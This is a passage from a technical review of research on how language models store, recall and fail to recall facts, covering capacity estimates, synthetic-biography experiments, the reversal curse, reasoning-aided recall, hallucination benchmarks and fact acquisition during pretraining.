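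The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said the opposite, and that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. When they corrected both problems, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. Li conceded that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models, and the revised version has cleaner questions, simpler scoring and wide ranges for its estimates.

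Recall at a given model size has barely improved, a finding that matters for long-tail facts and held up in every check. According to a rule of thumb called the "densing law", capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, scores on Li's questions would have risen about 1.3 percentage points a month, ten times the actual gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models of a given size did gain about 2 points a month. Li argues that a model can learn a general method once and reuse it, but has to store each unrelated fact separately. If a museum could plausibly have opened in any of 500 years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, regardless of how the model is trained.

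This is good evidence that developers have not found a way to compress the long tail of obscure facts. It does not show that the models have run out of capacity, because a model also misses obscure facts when it sees them too rarely. Li's results suggest that frequency matters a lot. For the best-known institutions and places in the test, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names on average, but only 47% of questions about founding years. A year takes few bits to store, but most pages that mention a famous bridge leave out the year it opened.

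### A small corpus in a large model

The 265 articles and books that Yang and colleagues used come to 1.3 million tokens, and their model had 8 billion parameters. The same formula that gave 704 bits for a random sequence gives an upper limit for this corpus. A token from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most log₂ V bits, which is 17 bits for a vocabulary of 131,072. Llama 3's vocabulary is slightly smaller. The corpus therefore holds at most:

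$$1.3 \text{ million} \times 17 \approx 22 \text{ million bits}$$

At 2 bits per parameter, the model can hold 16 billion bits, so the corpus would fill about 0.14% of that capacity. Less favourable assumptions change this figure only slightly.

| Assumption | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 8 billion parameters | Share the corpus would fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data, very long training | 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 0.08% |
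| 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 16 billion bits | 0.14% |
| 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 8 billion bits | 0.28% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 5.6 billion bits | 0.4% |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths of the text unlearnable | 0.05 | 0.4 billion bits | 5.5% |

The 17-bit limit is also far too high for real prose, which a pretrained model can already partly predict. If the model's loss on the corpus were 2 nats per token before training, the text would contain about 2.9 bits of new information per token, or less than 4 million bits in total. Even at the 17-bit limit, Hitachi's 18.3 million tokens would fill about 0.2% of its 72-billion-parameter model.

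Limited capacity therefore helps explain why pretraining on trillions of tokens leaves out so many obscure facts, but it can't by itself explain why a model fails to learn a few hundred documents. Llama-2 failed on the film articles even though it had room to store them almost word for word.

Spare capacity might even be part of the problem. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on web text, the models first memorised passages, and began to do better on new text only once the data exceeded their capacity. One explanation is that a model with no room left has to store what passages have in common. A large model trained on a small corpus doesn't run out of room, so it can lower its loss by memorising each sentence. The comparison is loose because their models were trained from scratch, while Llama-2 already had a good grasp of English.

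Low-rank adapters may be an exception. Adding an adapter with 131,000 trainable weights to each of 200 matrices gives about 26 million weights. If these also stored 2 bits each, the corpus at its upper limit would use more than 40% of their capacity. The capacity studies did not measure adapters, so this estimate is only a rough reason to avoid very small ones.

### What if the weights are already full?

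The calculation assumes the 8 billion parameters are empty, but pretraining has already filled them. Fifteen trillion tokens of web text surely contain far more than 16 billion bits of facts, so the model may have no room for new facts.

Lu and colleagues took a pretrained Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and an untrained copy of the same design, and trained both on 4.3 million company facts. Both memorised all of them. That is more than three facts for every token in the 265 articles and books, in a model one-sixteenth the size. The pretrained model was also slightly better at guessing facts about companies it had not seen, at 32.6% against 30.4%. Because both models memorised everything, we can't tell from this experiment whether pretraining leaves less room near the limit. The team also did not measure what the pretrained model forgot.

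A model whose weights are full can still learn, because training can reuse them. Continued pretraining without replay rewards only the prediction of the new text, so it does nothing to protect the weights that hold older facts. If new bits replaced old ones one for one, learning the corpus would erase at most 0.14% of what the model had stored. In practice, new facts can overwrite far more than the space they need. A lack of free space would therefore damage what the model already knew much more than it would limit its ability to store the new documents.

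## Invented biographies: facts memorised but not usable

Llama-2's failure on the film articles is hard to explain from the articles alone, because the model had already been trained on much of the web, including many other texts about films. In *Knowledge Storage and Extraction* (2023), an earlier paper in the same series as their capacity study, Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing all the facts and training small models only on those facts.

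### 100,000 people, six questions each

Each of 100,000 invented people had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The first five were drawn at random from lists, such as 300 universities and 263 employers. The work city was wherever the employer had its headquarters. A program then wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, one sentence per attribute, and picked the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates.

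One of these people is Anya Briar Forger. Her biography has six sentences. The first, the only one to name her, says she "was born on October 2, 1996". The next three cover her childhood in Princeton, her time at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and her focus on Communications. The fifth reads "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms", and the last says she worked in Menlo Park. In the basic version of the experiment, each person had one such biography, with the sentences in the same order for everyone.

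The main model used the GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, and trained for 80,000 steps, or about 540 passes through the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on six questions about each of 50,000 people, half of the total, and tested it on the same questions about the other half. One question was "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" The model had trained on the biographies of the people in the test but not on any questions about them. The fine-tuning gave it ample opportunity to learn what the questions meant.

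After pretraining, the model predicted the attribute tokens in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it also answered nearly all of its training questions correctly. But it got only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people right.

More than half of that score came from birth date, which every biography stated first and the model got right 33% of the time. It named the right work city 13.8% of the time, but always answering New York would have scored 13.7%, because so many of the companies have their headquarters there. It scored 2.3% on university, 4.0% on major and 1.1% on employer.

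Allen-Zhu and Li tried several ways to overcome this failure. They trained a model with 682 million parameters for about 1,350 passes over the training data, and it failed too. The personal details would fill well under 1% of a model that size, so capacity was not the obstacle. They also varied the fine-tuning settings, but even low-rank adapters, which leave the memorised biographies intact, raised the score only slightly. To make the text more realistic, they had Meta's Llama model write the biographies as short pieces of ordinary prose. A model trained on one of these per person scored 10.0%.

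### How the employer gets tied to the wrong words

When training reaches the words "She had a professional role at", the model has to predict "Meta". Its loss on that token is:

$$-\log P(\text{Meta} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major})$$

The model can use not only the name but everything else in the first four sentences. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which gives 13.4 million combinations for only 100,000 people, so fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with someone else. "October 2, 1996" and "Princeton" therefore identify Anya almost as well as her name does, and her university and major narrow the possibilities further.

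The model can reach the lowest possible loss by storing a link to Meta from her name, from that date and city, or from some mixture of all the earlier details. Next-token training does not favour any of these, because they all predict the token equally well. Further passes through the data don't correct this, since exactly the same words come before "Meta" every time.

The question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" requires something different:

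$$P(\text{Meta} \mid \text{name})$$

The question about Anya's employer contains no date, city, university or major. If the model's stored link to Meta starts from those details, the question won't trigger it. Fine-tuning on questions about other people can teach the model to answer with a company name, but it can't create a link from Anya's name to Meta, because those questions contain no information about Anya.

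The birth date is the exception because only the name and a few other words come before it, so the model has to predict it mostly from the name. Even so, it predicted the date correctly in only a third of cases. One likely reason is that the link between name and date also depended on the wording of the sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that they could read the birth date from the model's internal vectors more accurately once the model had read a phrase such as "was born on".

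This also fits Geva and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 looks up a fact at the name of its subject, which works only if training has linked the attributes to that name.

### Looking for the employer inside the model

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with probes, which are small classifiers that extract information from a model's internal vectors. They froze the pretrained model, apart from a small adjustment to its token table, and ran the biographies through it. They took the last layer's vector at six positions, each just before one of the six attributes, and trained a linear classifier to identify the person's employer from these vectors. A linear classifier only computes weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, so it succeeds only if the vector encodes the employer in a simple form.

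With one fixed biography per person, the probe was correct about 2% of the time at the earlier positions and 99.5% of the time just before "Meta", after the model had read Anya's birth date, city, university and major. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, the probes identified all six attributes almost perfectly from the earliest position, before the model had read any of them.

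In another test, they gave the model only a person's name and trained a classifier on the resulting vector. Across the many versions of the dataset, the accuracy of these probes closely matched the model's accuracy on questions after fine-tuning. A linear probe could miss facts that a model stores in a more complicated way, so they also allowed the biography probes to adjust the attention layers slightly, but this made no significant difference.

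*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found something similar in pretrained models. It separates "active" facts, which help a model draw new inferences after fine-tuning, from "inert" ones, which the model can recall but not use in this way. Whether a linear classifier could read a fact before fine-tuning was a better predictor of whether the fact would be active than whether the model could recall it. This held after controlling for recall and for how often the subject appeared in text.

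Even when the text is varied, a model can still learn wrong links, because some details always appear together. In one dataset, the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city, while the order of these three pairs varied. The models predicted the second attribute of a pair much better after reading the first. More varied biographies weakened this effect but did not remove it. Technical manuals probably have the same weakness. If a default port number always follows the name of one configuration file, a model may link the number to the file instead of the product.

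Reading in both directions does not solve the problem either. Models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one on the same biographies and found that it did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes. A hidden "Bellevue" is easiest to guess from the "WA" right beside it, so the model learned to link the city to the state instead of to the person.

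### Five versions of the same life

If the problem is that each fact appears in a single fixed setting, varying the setting should help. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with 15 variants of the dataset, training for the same number of steps on each. With five biographies per person, each biography therefore appeared about 110 times in training instead of 540, while each fact appeared as often as before.

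| Pretraining text for each person | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography, same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, five sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |
| One biography, with questions about half of the people mixed in | 86.6% |

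The first five rows all have the same number of exposures, so the rise from 9.7% to 96.6% comes from variety alone. The web counts could not isolate this effect.

Reordering works because it leaves the name as the only cue that always comes before the employer. When one version of Anya's biography gives her employer before her birth date and another gives it after, the model sometimes has to predict "Meta" before the date has appeared. With five random orders, the chance that the employer comes before the date at least once is 97%.

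Shuffling the order of the facts only once made things worse. Each person still had a single fixed text, but the attribute that followed the name now varied from person to person. The fine-tuning questions were probably mostly about facts that the model had not stored at the name, so it had little to learn from them.

Replacing "she" with the person's full name also helped, even when each person had only one biography, with the facts in a fixed order. Accuracy rose from 2.3% to 63.0% on the university, from 4.0% to 55.7% on the major and from 1.1% to 50.5% on the employer. Accuracy on the work city hardly changed, at 14.1%. In these biographies the work city always follows the employer and is fully determined by it, so the model could still predict the city from the employer. An organisation can make the same change easily, using a script or a small model to replace "it" and "the system"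 with the product's name throughout a manual.

For the rewriting, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend a small model such as Llama-7B, which does not have to know the facts it is rewording. They report that even shuffling sentences or translating the text into French can help.

For the last row of the table, Allen-Zhu and Li instead trained a model from the start on everyone's biographies mixed with questions about half of the people, with four tokens of questions for every token of biography. The model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, although it had only one fixed biography for each of them. With the biographies that Llama wrote, the figure was 77.7%.

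The model first learned the facts about half the people from their questions and answers, then connected those facts with the same people's biographies. After that, it could also answer questions about people whose biographies were all it had seen. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test. A question might ask for an employer given only a name, so the model has to link the two while it is still learning the biographies, when doing so can still affect how it stores everyone else's facts.

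*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer recalls facts better after fine-tuning when pretraining uses more phrasings per fact and when there are more fine-tuning questions. The questions do not have to cover every fact, but they have to cover enough of the phrasings used in pretraining. Otherwise, the model can store a fact and still be unable to give it in an answer.

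### When only the celebrities have many biographies

An organisation may not be able to rewrite all its documents. To test whether rewriting some helps with the rest, Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people with five varied biographies each. They called these people celebrities, since famous people have many biographies on the web. The original group kept one biography each, with its sentences shuffled once. The team pretrained a model on both groups and fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only.

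Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although its biographies had not changed. With the Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes showed that the model now also stored more of the original group's attributes at their names. The same weights process every name, so when the model learns to store celebrities' attributes this way, it also does so for people described only once.

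The effect was weaker when the two groups' texts were less similar, for example when the original group's sentences stayed in a fixed order while the celebrities' varied, or when only one group's biographies repeated the full name. Allen-Zhu and Li also replaced the celebrities' biographies with 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia articles and books, which made up half of the training text. The model's English improved, but it still struggled to answer questions about the people. In the successful runs, celebrities supplied five-sixths of the biographies, so the results don't show that rewriting a small share of a corpus would be enough.

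### A pretrained model that reads one document

These models had between 124 and 682 million parameters, started from random weights and read almost nothing but biographies. The facts they learned were also unusually simple. Each was a single value attached to a name, and most had no connection to any other. A language model that a company buys or downloads has already read millions of biographies, product pages and quiz questions. It has seen the same celebrities described in many ways, and many questions alongside the documents that answer them.

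The 9.7% figure does not hold for Llama-2, which did better on the film articles even at its smaller size. The 70-billion-parameter version rose from 17.2% before training to 41.7% after it. Fine-tuning on questions about other films raised it to 46.4%, compared with 78.2% when it had the article in its prompt. Jiang and colleagues note that this gain differs from the biography result, where fine-tuning after pretraining hardly worked. They think Llama-2 had already learned from its varied pretraining text to retrieve facts from its weights when answering questions.

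Allen-Zhu and Li cite the same study as confirmation that their findings hold for a pretrained model. Both readings are partly right. Pretraining clearly makes the failure less severe, but when given the article, the larger model could answer about half of the questions it had missed after training.

Training on questions early helped here too. When Jiang and colleagues trained the larger model on all the articles mixed with questions about other films, it scored 57.1%. When they trained it on those questions before the articles, it scored 62.7%. Their explanation is that questions are simple and articles are dense, so a model that has already learned how people ask for facts stores an article's facts in a more useful form.

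Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) pose a more serious challenge in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They made pretrained models memorise facts in a single fixed form. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother. Each training text consisted of a name, a token with no meaning, and the answer. After 20 passes, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered only 36% of normally worded prompts correctly. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on 50 of the facts per relation, using one ordinary phrasing. Accuracy on the other facts rose to 76%.

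More memorisation led to better recall. For the facts about authors, the model scored 35% on new phrasings after three passes through the fixed texts and 98% after twenty. This contradicts the idea that repeating one fixed text is harmful in itself. The two-stage method also worked in seven other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

This result does not contradict the explanation based on context. The model could link the answer only to the name and the meaningless token, because these texts contained no birth date or university, so it could not make the mistake it made with Anya. An ordinary document contains many other details. Together, the two experiments suggest that the other details around a fact do more harm than repetition does. The experiments also differ in size, with 100 facts per relation in one and 100,000 biographies in the other.

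For a company that trains a pretrained model on one manual, the basic version of the experiment is still the closest match. The manual states most facts once, in a fixed order, and often calls the product "it". Extra training passes repeat the same cues in the same places. Pretraining may make facts usable if they resemble what the model has read many times, such as who founded a company or when a product came out. It is less likely to help with a log file's retention period or the order in which three departments must give an internal approval.

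The experiment doesn't show how many rewordings such a model needs. Five were enough for six simple attributes, but Yang and colleagues estimate that real documents need hundreds or thousands. Lee and colleagues note that studies disagree even on whether paraphrases do more than plain repetition.

### Using a fact after storing it

Answering "Which company did she work for?" is the simplest use of a stored fact. In the companion paper, *Knowledge Manipulation* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li took models that had been trained on the varied biographies and could recall almost every birth month and 98% of majors. They fine-tuned these models on questions that need a step beyond recall, then tested them on people left out of the fine-tuning.

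In one test, the model had to say whether a person was born in an even month. Sorting twelve months into two groups should take very few examples, but after training on 10,000 people, the model was right only 76% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. In a harder test, each of the 100 majors had an arbitrary "luckiness" score, and the model had to say which of two people had the luckier major. It was right 53.9% of the time after training on 50,000 people, and even a larger model trained on 2.5 million examples barely beat guessing. When the model wrote out the two majors before answering, it scored 99.6%, but practising this way did not help when it had to answer directly.

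The models also had trouble giving part of a fact. They could state Anya's full birth date but often not the year alone. In the biographies, the year always follows the month and day, so the models had learned to produce it after them. This is the same problem as with the employer, on a smaller scale.

The worst results came from inverse search, in which the question gives the attributes and asks for the name. Accuracy was close to zero even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for the first name. Training on five varied biographies per person did not help, and neither did mixing such questions into pretraining. The models succeeded only when the training text put some of the attributes before the name. This failure is called the reversal curse, and it means that a trained model may be unable to say which customer reported a certain fault.

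Large commercial models made similar mistakes. GPT-4 gave the right birth date for 99% of about 4,800 celebrities, but when asked directly whether each was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li later found the same kinds of failure in GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. Those models are now old, and newer ones usually write out their reasoning before answering, the step that fixed the questions about majors. Writing out the reasoning helps less with inverse search, because a model can't work out a name if it can't get there from any of the details it has.

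Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that the failure of inverse search is a fundamental limit of models that read from left to right now looks too strong. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters on facts in one direction only, and it almost never answered correctly in the other. When they changed how they prepared the training data, it answered correctly half of the time.

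One workaround let GPT-4 find the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one and recited the verse with that number. Bible texts on the web often print the number both before and after the verse, so the model had learned to recall each from the other. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents for the same reason.

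## Current large models: facts stored but not recalled

The biography experiments showed that very small models can store a fact without being able to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same failure in 13 large models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The title's empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and its lost key is a stored fact the model can't recall. Both count as wrong answers on ordinary tests.

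### Ten tasks for each fact

The team took facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers very probably include in pretraining. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group, Friends Again. To test whether a model had stored this fact, the team gave it the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name and had it complete the sentence. Chat models don't always continue a text as expected, so another version ended the passage with a question asking for the bassist's name.

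To test recall, the team removed the passage and asked four questions. They asked for the bassist twice, once in Wikipedia's wording and once in everyday wording. They also reversed the fact and asked twice which band Paterson had formed with the three musicians. Each question also had a multiple-choice version, which brings the total to ten tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and the team dropped any fact whose questions turned out to have several possible answers in a web search. That left 2,150 facts. Each model attempted every task eight times with step-by-step reasoning before the answer and eight times without, for a total of about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded them. The grade for a question q is:

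$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Here c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones, leaving out refusals and partial answers. A fact counts as stored if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks, and as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four questions. Models always took the storage tests without reasoning, so that they could not work out answers they had not stored.

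### Five profiles

Each fact then falls into one of five profiles for each model. The table gives the percentage of facts in each.

| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Not stored, but answered with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
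| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 stored 95%. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts even though it had stored them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With reasoning, each model recalled more than half of the stored facts it had missed.

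Larger Gemma 3 models stored more facts and also directly recalled a larger share of the facts they had stored, from about 6% in the smallest model to about 47% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues instead conclude from these models that larger models store more but do not necessarily recall better. The share of facts stored but not recalled does rise with size, from 13% to 32%.

### Popular facts and rare ones

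The team also compared facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones.

In the document-count study described earlier, Kandpal and colleagues took low accuracy on rare facts as a failure to learn them. In the largest current models, though, much of the low accuracy seems to come from failing to recall facts the models have stored. Failure to learn still explains low accuracy in smaller models, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma had stored less than half of the facts. Organisations often train models of about that size on their own documents.

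Even the rare facts here have a Wikipedia page, and page visits are only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in the training data. Li's test of much more obscure facts does not suggest that current models have stored nearly everything on the web.

### "A is B" and "B is A"

Recall failed more often on questions that reversed the fact than on questions that kept its original order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues had named and measured this problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 rewordings of each fact that also put the description before the name. When asked newly worded questions that gave the description, such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When given the name and asked for the description,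 it was right 0.1% of the time.

GPT-3 failed in the same way when the training statements put the name first. It produced the description from the name half the time, but never the name from the description. It gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra examples of other facts in both orders did not help. Models could easily reverse the same facts when they were in the prompt.

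Part of the cause is the next-token loss, which trains a model to predict text only in the order it was written. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that changing the training objective makes a large difference on a test of reversed facts. Llama scored 0%, while GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text, scored about 80%.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, correctly naming Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example. When they gave it a parent's name and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. The web presumably has many more pages that go from Tom Cruise to his mother than from her to him. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the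 Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but the names left intact. For the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversed questions than models trained only on forward text.

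By these standards, the 13 models handled reversed questions well. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions followed Wikipedia's order and 74% when they were reversed. This is probably because the web often states Wikipedia's facts in both orders, whereas Berglund's invented facts never appeared in both.

On multiple-choice questions, the gap disappeared. Nine models did better on the reversed questions than on the others, and the remaining four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have linked the two names in both directions and that their only difficulty is producing the answer. The result doesn't establish this, because a link in one direction would be enough to pick the right option. With "Love and Money" listed among the options, a model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson, which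 is the order in which it learned the fact.

### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for rare ones and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it cut the gap between the two question orders from 9 points to 2. These gains are surprising because a question about a bassist has no steps to work through.

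Among the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but not directly recalled, and less than 20% of those they had not stored. Reasoning therefore seems mainly to help models recall facts they have already stored, rather than work out or guess answers from other facts. Prompting Gemma 3 to reason was less useful, and its developers had not trained it to reason in the same way. The larger Gemma models were more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to be right consistently.

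Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, separated two ways in which reasoning helps. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash short factual questions from two test sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with normal reasoning. On EntityQuestions, it was 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. Even when the extra tokens carry no information, they give the model more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then began to fall.

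The content of the reasoning mattered too, especially when the team allowed the model many attempts at each question. They extracted the related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model did clearly better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, it named the wrong man when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but correctly named Birendra when given the list of earlier kings it had produced.

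Recalling related facts wrongly can lead the model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

Models also don't automatically reason in the way that best retrieves facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models answered factual questions better when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved their recall.

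Reasoning may help less with facts from a private manual. It can help the model recall the other settings in a configuration file only if training stored them in a form the model can reach from the question. Similarly, listing candidate answers to a reversed question helps only if the list includes the right one.

### Does completing the passage prove storage?

A model might complete a Wikipedia passage by guessing. The text before Paterson's name mentions Glasgow, the year 1985 and the other three members, which leaves fewer plausible names. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess, and kept only about a third of the candidates after checking them with several prompts. The smallest Gemma model also completed only 14% of the facts, so a model that knows little can rarely guess the answer from the passage. But a large model can guess better, and the study did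 not directly measure how often large models guessed correctly. Testing them on passages written after their training data ended would show how often, because they could not have stored those passages.

The definitions also widen the gap. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. By this standard, GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of its stored facts, but the figure rises to 82.9% if only the two questions in Wikipedia's order count. About half of its apparent recall problem therefore comes from requiring the reversed answers too, and a fact counted as not recalled can often be recalled in one direction. Requiring both directions is reasonable for a support assistant, which may have to find a product from its fault as well as a fault from its product.

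The biography experiments raise a further doubt about the metaphor. The model that completed Anya's biography had tied her employer partly to her birth date and city. Some of the Wikipedia facts may also be tied to surrounding details, and having the model complete the original passage does not distinguish them from facts stored under the right name.

Other sites repeatedly copy and reword Wikipedia's facts, which doesn't happen with private documents. This may explain why Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between Wikipedia's wording and everyday wording in any of 104 statistical tests, whereas the models trained on a single biography per person failed when the wording changed. The researchers caution that their results may not extend beyond Wikipedia. A model of the same size trained on a manual could fail to store the manual's facts, or store them but recall far fewer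 than GPT-5 does.

An organisation could use the same method to find out which problem its model has. If the trained model can't complete passages from the manual, it needs more exposures to the text or better training settings. If it can complete them but fails the questions, it needs to see the facts in more varied forms. The full set of tests costs about $500 for a leading commercial model, and less without the multiple-choice questions. The organisation's staff would have to check the questions for ambiguity, because a web search can't check questions about private documents.

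### Guessing when recall fails

A model that can't recall a fact often gives a wrong answer instead of admitting it. In Calderon's tests, refusals and partial answers together made up less than 5% of responses, although the instructions to give only a short answer probably encouraged guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing too, because they penalize a wrong answer no more than a missing one. It introduced a closed-book test that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering.

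The test's publisher, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, also reports a "hallucination rate":

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A model that knows a great deal can still answer wrongly, instead of declining to answer, on a large share of the questions it does not get right. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of answers correct at its highest setting. Its net score of 67 implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong, more than half of the questions it did not get right. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

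Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came next at 8%, so a low rate shows that a model holds back answers, not that it has broad knowledge. Rates can change quickly between models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. These two rates are not comparable with rates from the newer version of the test, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

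The rate does not separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but couldn't recall. Similarly, when a company's model wrongly answers a question about the company's manual, the company can't tell from the answer alone whether the model never stored the fact or just couldn't recall it.

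## Adding single documents during training: repetition, paraphrase and other forms

Most of the experiments so far tested models after training had ended. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learned facts step by step. They used OLMo, whose developers publish saved versions from different points in its pretraining and the exact sequence of text it was trained on. The team resumed pretraining from these versions and replaced a small part of the text with invented documents.

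GPT-4 wrote 120 documents in the style of Wikipedia articles. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, led by a prime minister called Zorgon. The model being trained read 40 of them ten times each in identical form, at intervals of 100 training steps. It read another 40 at the same intervals in ten different wordings, and the last 40 only once. Each step used a batch of 2,048 sequences (about 4 million tokens), nearly all ordinary pretraining text. After the insertions stopped, training continued on ordinary text for 1,500 steps.

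To track what the model learned from each document, the team gave it 15 sentences with the last words missing. Five came directly from the document, five reworded those sentences, and five combined facts from different parts of the document.

### What one exposure adds

At every step, the team recorded ℓ, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the missing words. The gain from one exposure is:

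$$E = \ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}$$

The peak is the highest value in the 50 steps after the exposure, because the training algorithm spreads the effect of each batch over several steps. Each exposure raised ℓ almost at once, and training on the ordinary text that followed reversed part of the gain. The model learned a fact only if it gained more from each exposure than it lost before the next.

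The first exposure brought the largest gain, and a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. More pretraining made no clear difference, as versions trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about the same amount from a new document. An organisation therefore can't expect a longer-trained model of the same size to learn its manuals in fewer exposures.

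### How fast the gain fades

The share of the gain that is left t steps after the last peak is:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{start}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{start}}}$$

Here ℓ with the subscript "start" is the value before the model first saw the document. R fell in a nearly straight line when the team plotted it against the logarithm of time:

$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

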